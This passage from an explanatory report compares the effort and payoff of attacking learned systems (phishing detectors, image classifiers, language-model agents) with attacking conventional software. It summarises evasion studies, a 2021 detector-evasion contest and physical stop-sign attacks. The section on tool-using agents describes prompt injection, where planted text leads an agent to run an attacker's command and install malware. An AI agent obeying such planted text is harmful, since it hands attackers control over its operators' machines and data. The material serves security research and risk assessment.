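| Adding several forms or images | 10 |
| Changing the background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these methods requires a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how anyone made a given page, though they think it unlikely that attackers would choose a more demanding method when simple ones work. A more serious limitation is that their sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attack that worked perfectly would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts.

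Later papers repeat the finding more often than they test it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite it. The 2026 paper adds reasons specific to intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see the model's weights or send it test queries, and they can't change one property of the traffic without affecting others. The paper describes simple changes made blindly as the most practical attack.

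Later records don't show widespread criminal use of gradient-based attacks either. Intruders entered NEAR AI's systems through a flaw in an inference server, and thieves used stolen publishing credentials to spread malicious versions of LiteLLM. Attackers have also planted instructions for language models on web pages, though Google and Forcepoint found no sophisticated campaign. These attacks require ordinary break-in skills or plain writing.

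### Obstacles outside the model

One reason is that the model is only part of a product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defence against spam as four layers. The first checks whether a program is acting rather than a person. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, for example with a classifier that detects nudity.

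The first layer is likely to detect the many similar queries that an attack such as HopSkipJump needs. A blocked attacker doesn't know which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same image, because the system can remove a post, require proof that the user is human, or wait. The attacker may also not know how the system resizes or converts an image, and a change tuned to one method can disappear under another.

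Attacks that use physical objects are even harder. In a 2024 talk, Hammel showed an altered picture of a stop sign that a model classified as a 50 speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence. When he photographed the same picture with a smartphone, the model classified it as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. The attack needed the model's weights and an exact copy of the altered pixels. Larger stickers survive camera noise better, but people notice them more easily.

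An open contest in 2021 removed most of these obstacles. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change their code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven machine-learning detectors. The detectors returned a probability for every query. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Final place | Queries |
|---|---|
| First | 320 |
| Second | 343 |
| Third | 608 |
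| Fourth | 9,982 |

The winners, two specialists, needed fewer than five queries for each of the 70 evasions, but they made their last submission after 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see what rivals did, so they worked fewer than 84 person-days. Even so, their attack, which used the fewest queries, probably did not take the least labour. The fourth team automated its search and probably spent little human effort on its 9,982 queries.

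*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) concludes that many attacks on models are too unlikely, or too easy to handle by other means, to justify the cost of a robust model. This is reasonable advice for a company with a limited budget, but it is a judgement about risk, not about how strong models are. Criminals may ignore gradients because a blurred logo already works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gives another reason in a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He says the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not the optimisation.

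### From a wrong label to control of a machine

Fooling a classifier usually gets an attacker one wrong answer about one input. A fake face passes a check or a spam message reaches an inbox, but the attacker has to alter the next face or message too. Log4Shell could give an attacker control of a server, any data on it and any other machine that trusted it. This difference in damage explains why security teams worked through the holidays on Log4j, while many developers of machine-learning products told interviewers they had never thought about securing their models.

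Agents that use tools narrow the gap. If an agent can run commands, planted text that makes it run the attacker's command can have the same effect as an exploit, without any memory error. In Hu, Jacob and colleagues' software-repair tests, described earlier, fixed attacks succeeded 97% of the time against an agent with no defence. One success may be enough, because the command can install ordinary malware that no longer depends on the model.

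The attack remains less dependable than a good exploit for a coding error, which often works every time on the same version of a program. An agent that follows planted text once may ignore it the next time, and only 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the public competition against frontier models. The agent's operator can also withhold the tools that would make an attack worthwhile.

### The six measures of ease

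The table applies the measures introduced at the beginning to four kinds of target. The entries come from different years and tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

| Measure | Image classifier | Language-model agent | Shared library | Bespoke program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Easy if the weights are public; harder behind several layers of checks | Text on a page that the agent reads | Public source code, and any server that outsiders can reach | Usually only what the program exposes |
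| Skill | Low with the weights and a free package | Low for plain instructions, higher against strong safeguards | High to find a flaw, low once someone publishes an exploit | No comparable evidence |
| Money and queries | About 1,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, successful for half of them at 16/255 | 3.2% of attempts succeeded in a competition | About $1,000 for 21 FFmpeg flaws, without the cost of exploits | No evidence |
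| Reuse | 7–20% on average between deepfake detectors, using one surrogate | The same page can reach many agents, but success varies by model | Heartbleed: 24–55% of popular encrypted sites | One victim per exploit, though types of mistake recur |
| Time until repair | No complete repair known | No complete repair known | Heartbleed: 3% of encrypted sites still vulnerable after almost two months | No evidence for in-house code alone |
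| Damage | Usually one wrong label | Whatever the agent's tools allow | Up to control of the machine | Up to control of the machine; frequency unknown |

Attacking the classifier takes less skill than attacking the library, and the classifier's weakness is harder to remove. An attack on the library can be reused more and does more damage, and the cost of finding the library's flaws is falling. The column for bespoke programs has the most gaps, although people often have such programs in mind when they call older systems safer.

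None of the experiments behind these entries directly compares the effort needed to attack hand-written and learned systems. A fair test would give equally skilled attackers the same goal, such as getting a malicious file past a scanner, and set some of them against hand-written signatures and others against a learned detector. It would count their working hours as well as their queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021. In a talk on that review, they reported that only three of the papers gave a cost in dollars, which covered expenses alone, and that none measured human effort.
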